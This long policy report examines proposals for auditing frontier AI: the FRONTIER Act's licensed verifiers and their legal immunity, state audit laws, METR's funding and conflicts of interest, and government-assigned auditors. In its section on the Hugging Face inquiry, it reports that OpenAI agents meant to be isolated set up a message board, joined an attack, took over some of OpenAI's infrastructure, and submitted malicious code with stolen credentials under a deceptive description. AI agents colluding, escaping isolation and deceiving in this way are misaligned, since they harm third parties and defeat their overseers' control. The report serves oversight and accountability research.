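Section 5(q) makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over any catastrophe involving a model that it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that term, which excludes even gross carelessness, from a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

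The victims would also need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the verifier's documents, which would contain most of the evidence, until a judge had considered whether to dismiss the suit. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion of equipment to an AI-driven cyberattack could not sue the verifier at all if nobody was hurt, even if it could prove that the verifier had lied.

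The developer would remain liable, so the immunity is quite different from the shield in the first version of SB 813. But the immunity removes much of the verifier's financial reason to be careful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a verifier could spend $300,000 on extra tests that would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The tests would be worth $10 million to society (0.5% of $2 billion). The verifier has $50 million in assets, which it could lose in court, and a licence that will bring $20 million in future profits.

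Without immunity, the tests would save the verifier 0.5% of $70 million, or $350,000, so they would be just about worth their cost. With immunity, only the licence is at stake, so the saving falls to $100,000 and the verifier is financially better off skipping the tests. A conscientious verifier might run them anyway.

Abolishing the immunity would have a limited effect. On the same figures, a verifier that could lose everything would still have only $70 million at stake in a $2 billion accident, because it could not pay damages beyond that amount. This is why advocates of insurance want the assessor to have far more capital at risk.

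The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan doesn't mention the immunity, so we can only guess why the sponsors included it. The most likely reason is that nobody would enter the market without it. Victims of a catastrophe would probably sue everyone involved, and a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could go bankrupt defending itself even if its work had been excellent. Fear of lawsuits might also lead verifiers to narrow the scope of their reports and fill them with disclaimers. But a cap on damages would have addressed most of these concerns while keeping careless verifiers partly liable.

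The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations wrote that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence, according to the Assembly committee. They were opposing a state bill on AI auditors, so their letter may overstate how much they want auditors to be liable. Still, their position is hard to reconcile with a federal law under which negligent verifiers could not be sued after the disasters they exist to prevent.

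### The bill's prospects and the state laws

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action as of September. Congress was slow with AI bills in general. House committees approved eleven over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. Its supporters must then reintroduce it and start over in committee. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, which should make reintroducing it easier.

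Developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and issued a licence the next day, the duty would begin about eighteen months after the bill became law.

Several states have moved faster, though none has adopted the full scheme:

| State measure | What it does |
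| --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | The state approves IVOs, but nobody has to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register with the state before they can sell or carry out AI audits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies how to license IVOs and recommends legislation |

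Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813, CIO Dive reported. If Virginia's study goes as planned, legislators there could consider a licensing bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

Illinois is the only one of the three that requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. The auditor's report must include almost the same contents as the report from the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, including the lead auditor's signature. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. The audit checks only whether a developer complies with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, and not whether that framework is adequate. An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, would have required an annual audit, but legislators removed the clause before the bill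 passed.

The FRONTIER Act would probably override Illinois's audit requirement. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. Courts might have to decide whether "new" includes laws already in force, but Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The ban on state rules would apply at once, but developers would have up to a year to hire their first auditor under the federal law, so Illinois could lose its audits before the federal ones began. SB 813 would probably survive, since it imposes no obligation on developers.

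### Shopping for a lenient verifier

The most common objection is that developers will choose whichever licensed verifier is easiest to satisfy. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought certifiers under the original SB 813 would have "an inherent conflict of interest" and might lower their standards to attract clients. Critics often point to credit-rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008 while being paid by the banks selling those securities.

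King expects competition to push the other way. He argues that no developer wants a verifier that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But careful work is often slow and expensive, and a developer about to release a model wants a quick, inexpensive assessment and would usually prefer to pass it. Competition will improve the quality of assessments only if customers, investors or regulators favor developers that use rigorous verifiers, and redacted reports would make it difficult to tell which verifiers are rigorous.

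The small number of clients makes the problem worse. There are only about five frontier developers, so a verifier might have two clients and lose half its income if one left. The bill does not limit how often a developer may change verifiers or require it to explain each change. The regulations could do both. Requiring a developer to keep the same verifier for several years would also make it harder to shop for a lenient one.

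Under the bill, the government gets each report directly, so a developer cannot hide a bad one by dismissing the verifier that wrote it, and officials would notice if the next verifier suddenly found nothing wrong. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings. These safeguards would probably catch a verifier that ignored obvious problems. They are less useful against one that settles every close question in its client's favour, because it can defend each decision on its own.

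In its June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic suggests funding evaluators through government grants or a common fund so that they do not depend on any one developer for money. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

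### Who checks the verifiers

Running the FRONTIER Act's scheme well would require the government to master a fast-moving technology, which licensing is supposed to make unnecessary. The Under Secretary would have to judge whether every part of a verifier's plan was adequate, whether its methods had become obsolete, and whether the models it had passed were safe enough. An official who cannot tell a good test of a model's hacking ability from a bad one cannot do any of this, and the verifiers would end up policing themselves.

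The objection came up in California as well, where several groups doubted that the attorney general's office had the staff or technical knowledge to assess certifiers. The next plan was a seven-member commission on AI standards, but the state Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law gives the work to an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know the technology, but their employers will also have views on how strict an auditor should be.

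Checking a verifier's work takes fewer people than doing it. An office could examine a sample of assessments closely, and the FRONTIER Act provides for panels of experts to advise on granting and revoking licences. This is a partial answer, and it depends on money and staff that the bill does little to secure. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary's office, yet the office would have to write several sets of regulations within 180 days and receive all the audit and assessment reports. The bill lets the office charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of a register of them.

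Insiders could tell the office what a verifier had missed, because the bill lets any member of the public report a safety incident in confidence. But the bill no longer includes the whistleblower protections from an earlier draft, so an employee who reports an incident could lose their job for it, which *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes.

King's solution is to build up CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It could develop methods that the licensing office and the verifiers would both use, without becoming a regulator itself. The sponsors' earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre until 2029, but the FRONTIER Act leaves that money out.

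## How today's evaluators guard their independence, and where critics find gaps

No government yet licenses the evaluators who work inside frontier developers, so these evaluators try to stay honest by writing their own conflict-of-interest rules, disclosing the terms on which they work and, in some cases, refusing the developers' money. Supporters of this approach can point to several evaluations that contradicted the developer. Critics answer that the developer still picks the evaluator, supplies the evidence and decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

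### Who pays METR

METR's independence matters much more than it used to. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Since then it has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, attacked the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

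Donors pay for almost all of METR's work. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. The donors it names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK's AI Security Institute also contributes, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

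METR could lose Anthropic's cooperation and still pay every salary, unlike a firm that depends on fees from one or two clients. But other evaluators may find this hard to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic money "unpredictable and insufficient" for the field as a whole, and a little-known evaluator probably could not raise $71 million.

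METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy. Staff write down the details of any potential conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. METR tries to remove such conflicts and promises to disclose any remaining ones in its reports.

### Six kinds of tie

An evaluator that refuses fees can still have other ties to a developer, though such ties don't prove that a finding was biased. Some of the examples below come from Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who published a two-part criticism of the evaluators in November and December 2026.

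- A developer may pay the evaluator a fee. METR refuses fees, but The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the paying customers of a growing trade.
- It may supply free computing credits, which let the evaluator run the developer's models at no cost. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the credits it used in the Hugging Face inquiry at roughly $400,000.
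- It may own part of the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, as Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026.
- Staff may move from one to the other. Curi reported in September that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.
- The same wealthy people may invest in the developer and give to the evaluator, usually through a charity. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that this pattern runs through much of the field.
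- The evaluator may need the developer's goodwill to get in again. METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the fullest test so far of an evaluator with deep access and no fee. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff working inside the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave METR free credits.

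METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Its redactions removed most of METR's best evidence, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot check whether it explains every redaction.

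Selective redaction can mislead readers even if the evaluator writes nothing false. Suppose METR had seen five pieces of evidence pointing to fast progress and five pointing to slow progress, and the developer redacted four of the first five. Readers would think the evidence mostly pointed to slow progress. METR guarded against this by keeping the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. This tells readers that important evidence is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for what it showed.

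According to Bot Mutiny, METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR further disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was meant to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer. METR could tell the public that the check had been dropped but had no power to make Anthropic complete it.

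In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic report, which required access to the private one. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

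METR had also criticised Anthropic in May, finding that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk (METR, 2026). It objected, among other things, to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on. METR therefore publicly contradicted Anthropic twice in six months while depending on it for access. This is good evidence that METR's ties do not silence it, but weaker evidence that they have no effect, since nobody knows what an evaluator without ties would have written.

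### The Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and one Redwood employee under contract to METR did the work. They found that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had set up a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

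OpenAI set the seven questions that the investigators could answer and the dates they could study. METR says the permitted period began on 26 June and that its team concentrated mostly on 7 to 13 July, which Fortune and some of OpenAI's critics give as the whole period. The restrictions on subject matter were more serious, because the investigators could not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack.

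The visit was supposed to last two days. After METR's team questioned how OpenAI had put together the data and pointed out that it was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a larger set of transcripts. A company that only wanted a favourable report would have had little reason to do that.

OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. It also limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the models' written reasoning, so METR paraphrased the others. After reading OpenAI's comments, METR made corrections and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

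On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators but argued that nobody should call the result independent. The reader thought OpenAI had broad editorial control and could refuse access next time. The claim about editorial control overstates OpenAI's formal power, because OpenAI could redact non-public information but not METR's opinions. But when nearly all the evidence is non-public, the right to redact it still gives a company considerable influence over what is published.

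METR could easily have paid for the $400,000 in computing credits itself, since that is about 0.6% of the $71 million it had just raised, although OpenAI also lifted its usual limits on how fast METR could send requests. The more serious problem is that OpenAI's credits buy OpenAI's models. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, and Stan noted that the AI they used came from the same model family that had taken part in the attack.

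Another LessWrong reader quoted a METR footnote that gives an example of what could go wrong. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description. The AI that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR thought the omission made the summary substantially misleading, but found no specific evidence that it was deliberate. METR caught this error, but people could not check every summary, so some similar errors may remain. Paying for the credits would not have prevented such errors, but using another company's model might have, if OpenAI had allowed its transcripts to be sent outside the company.

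One of the inquiry's lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. The public dates are consistent with this, since METR published its report on 26 August and Axios reported the appointment on 9 September. They do not show when OpenAI first approached him, and nothing suggests that the appointment affected the report.

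### Who could keep what out of METR's reports

METR accepted different terms from different companies, and sometimes from the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. The agreement predated Anthropic's October promise of deeper access, and METR expected different terms in future.

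The independence of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was better protected. METR tested the most capable internal models of four companies and wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

| METR's work | How it came about | What the developer could keep out |
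| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 | METR ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part | Non-public evidence |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | OpenAI asked for it and set the questions | Any non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic engaged METR | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic gave METR access and later dropped one of the planned checks | Any non-public information |

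A veto is more dangerous than a right to redact, because a company can use it in secret. If Anthropic had blocked the October review, the public might never have known that METR wrote one. Readers of a redacted report can see that something is missing, as long as the evaluator is allowed to say so.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November, OpenAI announced four assessors to meet its promise under the White House accord, and it chose all four itself. They are quite different organisations. Among them, METR refuses payment. Transluce is a nonprofit which, according to its *Governance*, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the network of evaluators that writes the field's main independence standard. Goodfire is a company whose outside investors have included Anthropic.

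If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire has a shareholder that would gain from a harsh report on OpenAI and a client, OpenAI, that would prefer a favorable one. These pressures might not cancel out. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings, so the more practical worry is probably whether OpenAI's secrets could reach a competitor. Bak-Coleman says the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment agreement, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

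OpenAI has a separate agreement with each assessor, so one might have to accept a veto that another had refused. METR usually discloses such terms when it publishes a report. If the other three do the same, readers can compare how much freedom each assessor had.

### What the evaluators' own standards require

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for evaluators inside every frontier developer, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out terms that such evaluators should insist on. More than a hundred people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter asks for the following:

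- Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds.
- The evaluator should keep full editorial control. Developers may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time.
- The evaluator should have the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, and be able to speak directly to the board.
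- It should have legal protection and secure funding in case its findings anger the developer.
- Each developer should bring in several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them say where they disagree.

The letter's terms allow evaluators to accept fees, which METR refuses. A developer could pay an evaluator $5 million a year under those terms, as long as the amount did not depend on the results. METR's own recent work would not meet the terms for other reasons. Anthropic's power to veto the October review is incompatible with full editorial control, and its right to redact *any* non-public information in November was wider than the letter allows. Both arrangements began before the letter appeared.

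The Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025. It runs to about nineteen pages and comes with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report. In the second part of his criticism, Bak-Coleman goes through the clauses on independence and looks for conflicts that they would miss:

| Clause of AEF-1 | What it asks | What Bak-Coleman says it misses |
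| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | The developer under evaluation did not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | Control by a rival developer |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation | Conflicts that none of the specific questions brings up |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator disclosed equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in it | A competitor may own a stake as long as the evaluator discloses it |
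| 2.4(5) | Whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

Bak-Coleman's strongest objection is that clause 2.4(5) covers only people who work for both organisations at the same time. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and later helped with the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. METR's staff list includes him. The report's checklist does not mention his recent job at OpenAI, and the clause did not require it to. Bak-Coleman also cites a consultant whom OpenAI credited in its GPT-4o safety report and who later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of the same model.

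Scientific journals ask for more. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Two American heart associations treat a tie to a competitor as relevant when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation firm with money from the charity of one of the AI company's investors. While he is evaluating the AI company, it offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

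He may be right about the checklist, but clause 2.4 is a general request to disclose potential conflicts, and a pending job offer is plainly one. When a METR employee had talked to Anthropic about a job, METR correctly answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment, then disclosed the talks anyway. A less conscientious evaluator could have stopped at "no". It would be easy to fix the checklist by asking about the past four years, job offers and close relatives.

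A disclosure rule would let people with recent industry ties evaluate models, but a four-year ban would exclude many of the people who could do the job. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. The METR employee who found the hidden flaw in Anthropic's monitoring needed the sort of knowledge such people have.

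Some people involved with the Forum responded to the first part of Bak-Coleman's criticism by pointing him to AEF-1, which led him to write the second part. The second part came out on 3 December, so they have had little time to answer it. The Forum had already said in its letter that its list was not comprehensive and that "far more work will be necessary".

### Shared donors and a shared outlook

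In his first article, Bak-Coleman argues that rich investors in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn fund organisations that call themselves independent evaluators. Staff, he says, move among the companies, the charities and the evaluators.

He published an interactive map of these links and says he used AI extensively to make it, so each link needs checking. Some are easy to confirm. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. METR lists Longview's pooled fund among its donors. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also signed the Forum's letter as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so replacing auditors with insurers would not necessarily bring in new people.

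Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test to METR. He asks whether a reasonable person would trust inspectors of BP and Shell less if a charity built on oil money funded them. Many people would. He argues that an evaluator needs the public's trust to be useful, and can lose it through its connections even if its work is honest. He does not claim that any particular evaluator has lied.

In a September post on X, Bass (2026) made the much stronger accusation that METR is in effect on Anthropic's payroll. He argued that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares and is the main funder of METR's whole circle.

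METR's published list of donors does not include Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete. Good Ventures could still have contributed indirectly, through a pooled fund such as Longview's that combines money from several donors. Even if it did, METR's incentive to go easy on Anthropic is weak. A harsh report would reduce METR's funding only if it lowered Anthropic's value, the foundation made smaller grants as a result, and the cut reached METR. Bass offers the financial connection as proof that METR cannot assess Anthropic independently, but does not identify a finding that METR changed because of it.

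The political criticism is that evaluators think alike. Bass calls their world an "ideological monoculture" that profits from fear of AI. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. The claim that evaluators think alike is partly true. METR says openly that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and many people who work in AI safety came to it through effective altruism.

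People with that worry might be expected to exaggerate the danger, and critics accuse evaluators of doing so, but they also accuse the same organisations of playing it down to please developers. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, whose author fears that AI could cause human extinction, argues that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have ended up helping the AI companies. METR's November review fits neither accusation very well. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but it challenged Anthropic's claim to be below its warning threshold.

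A shared outlook may have more effect on what evaluators choose to study. METR concentrates on whether people could lose control of AI agents. An evaluator with different concerns might spend the same eleven weeks on emotional dependence or discrimination, and find problems that METR never looked for. The letter's request for several evaluators with different viewpoints is a sensible response. Its signatories include Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Miranda Bogen of CDT, one of the few Forum members that Bak-Coleman exempts from his criticism. But developers control how varied the viewpoints are, because they choose which evaluators to admit.

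### The next invitation

Evaluators can turn down fees, publish their donors and disclose job offers, but they cannot enter a developer's offices without its consent. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 contains nothing to stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

METR has admitted feeling this pressure. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, it wrote that it was "consciously aware" that its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to look into serious incidents in future. It said this awareness had affected judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

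Of everything the critics and METR have disclosed, this comes closest to evidence that a tie changed what an evaluator published. It concerns presentation. METR changed the emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, and it deserves credit for volunteering that. The change still matters because a busy reader may take away only the emphasis and tone.

METR's motive was also partly public-spirited, because it wanted other developers to keep inviting investigators, whether or not they chose METR. An evaluator with no financial ties to anyone would have the same reason to be tactful. Neither better conflict-of-interest rules nor the protection from retaliation that the Forum's letter requests would remove that reason. Secure funding and a ban on vindictive lawsuits would keep a blunt evaluator in business, but the developer could still invite a different one next time.

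## Letting a government, an industry body or a lottery choose the auditor

If a developer chooses its own auditor, a blunt auditor risks losing its place to a more tactful one. Some people would therefore have a government office, a body representing the whole industry or a lottery choose the auditor, but still make the developer pay.

### Who selects, who pays and who gets the report

Critics often object to developers hiring their own auditors. Hiring involves two decisions, who selects the auditor and who pays, and who receives the report is a third. A reform can change one of these without changing the others. METR doesn't accept fees from developers, but developers still decide whether to give it access. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would select and pay its verifier, but the government would get every report at the same time as the developer.

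| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who gets the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer's board |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer and the government |
| Government testing centre | The government | Mostly taxpayers | The government, which may share it |
| Evaluators under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | The EU | The European Commission |
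| Lottery | Chance, from an approved list | All developers, through a common fund | Whomever the rules name |
| Industry standards body | The body | Mostly the industry | Undecided |

If a developer pays its auditor but cannot choose or dismiss it, the auditor has little to gain by pleasing the developer, because it is paid either way. Supporters of these schemes therefore care more about who chooses the auditor than about who pays.

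### Government testers

The simplest scheme is government testing. The United States has CAISI and Britain has its AI Security Institute (AISI). Both employ their own testers, so a developer cannot replace them with a friendlier firm. But neither has regulatory powers, and developers take part voluntarily and can refuse testing altogether. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

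CAISI is also small, with about $15 million this year, of which $5 million is half of a two-year loan. AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found, and none from CAISI. AISI's extra money probably helps, although CAISI may have found problems that the companies did not publish.

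Political pressure is harder to fix than a small budget. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The government had chosen the tester and received the reports, but the public learned nothing from them.

That month the administration also used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), says the order followed a tip from another company, which had found a way around the model's safeguards. Officials treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, although it had similar capabilities. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the order, but Transformer concluded that the test findings had little influence on the decision. In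 this case politics affected what officials decided after the testing, rather than the testing itself.

Private auditors would not solve that problem by themselves. Sexton thinks they might shield decisions from the White House, but notes that under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would still decide whether to suspend a model. A court could provide a better check. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes letting named senior officials halt a dangerous model at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The paper also contains the fullest proposal for assigning auditors to developers.

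### Europe's power to appoint evaluators

The European Commission already has a legal power that CAISI and AISI lack. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do so when a developer's answers to its questions are not enough to show compliance, or when it wants to investigate a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models. A warning from the Act's scientific panel is one likely trigger.

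The developer must then give access to the model, which can include its source code. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

Article 92 provides for investigations when the Commission sees a need, so it does not give every developer a regular auditor. The Commission will also have to choose from the same small pool of experts as everyone else. If it appointed METR to investigate OpenAI, for example, METR could gain access without OpenAI's consent, but OpenAI might still exclude it from the next voluntary project after a harsh report.

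### What nine other industries do

Other industries have faced the choice between public and private auditors for decades. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit systems, which cover aircraft, medical software, company accounts, financial products, radio devices, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. All are American except the one for online platforms, which is European.

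Public bodies did more of the auditing where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and information was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, officials help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

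Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a rule with three steps:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, or if the auditor needs sensitive information, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. Auditors chosen by the company are suitable only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standard.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
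3. Give the work to the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

For frontier AI, they would have public bodies or their appointees run the tests that bear on national security and need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could review a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests through an ordinary interface. For example, a government team might test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, while a private firm checked whether staff had followed the company's safety framework.

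The rule's result depends heavily on how dangerous the person applying it thinks AI is. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high), averaging its risks and the difficulty of auditing it. Financial products scored 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Frontier AI ranged from 1.7 to 2.86, so two people applying the rule could disagree about whether to treat AI much like finance or like nuclear power.

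Stein and colleagues also recorded who audits each industry but, as they acknowledge, did not measure how well the audits work. They assume that a system works best when the auditor suits the industry. Their comparison shows that public auditing of dangerous technologies is normal, but it is much weaker evidence that public auditors would do a better job.

### How many people a government would need

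Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing frontier AI in a jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of staff. They scaled the number of audit staff in other industries to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion in revenue. This gave 600–900 people based on aviation and 100–200 based on medical devices. They call these estimates rough, and revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits.

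They also expect that collecting evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, which leads to a similar result. ARI wants examiners to cover five areas of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control. A full team of 12 for each area at each of five developers would come to 300 people. If each cost $400,000 a year (an invented figure), the total would be $120 million a year, eight times CAISI's budget.

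That is achievable if Congress wants it. Sexton calls for at least $100 million a year for CAISI, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI in its blueprint for federal regulation. But a House bill this summer would have raised CAISI's funding only to $20 million, because spending rules blocked a larger amount. A levy on developers could avoid that limit if Congress let CAISI keep the money. In the example above, each of the five developers would pay $24 million a year, which the largest could easily afford.

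Finding qualified examiners would be harder. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call talent the scarcest resource, since most people who can test frontier models properly now work for private companies. ARI suggests basing examiners at a national laboratory with special powers over hiring and pay. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of approved outside experts whom the government could appoint quickly. Either would help, but a government could hardly hire 300 qualified examiners in a year.

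### A second auditor that the government assigns

ARI would start with government examiners and bring in private auditors later, one area of risk at a time, once officials certified that enough good ones existed. When private auditors were first brought into an area, one chosen by the developer would work alongside the government's examiners. Eventually each developer would have two private auditors in each area, one it selected and one the government assigned. The government would always do some examinations itself, and it alone would judge whether a developer's safety framework was good enough.

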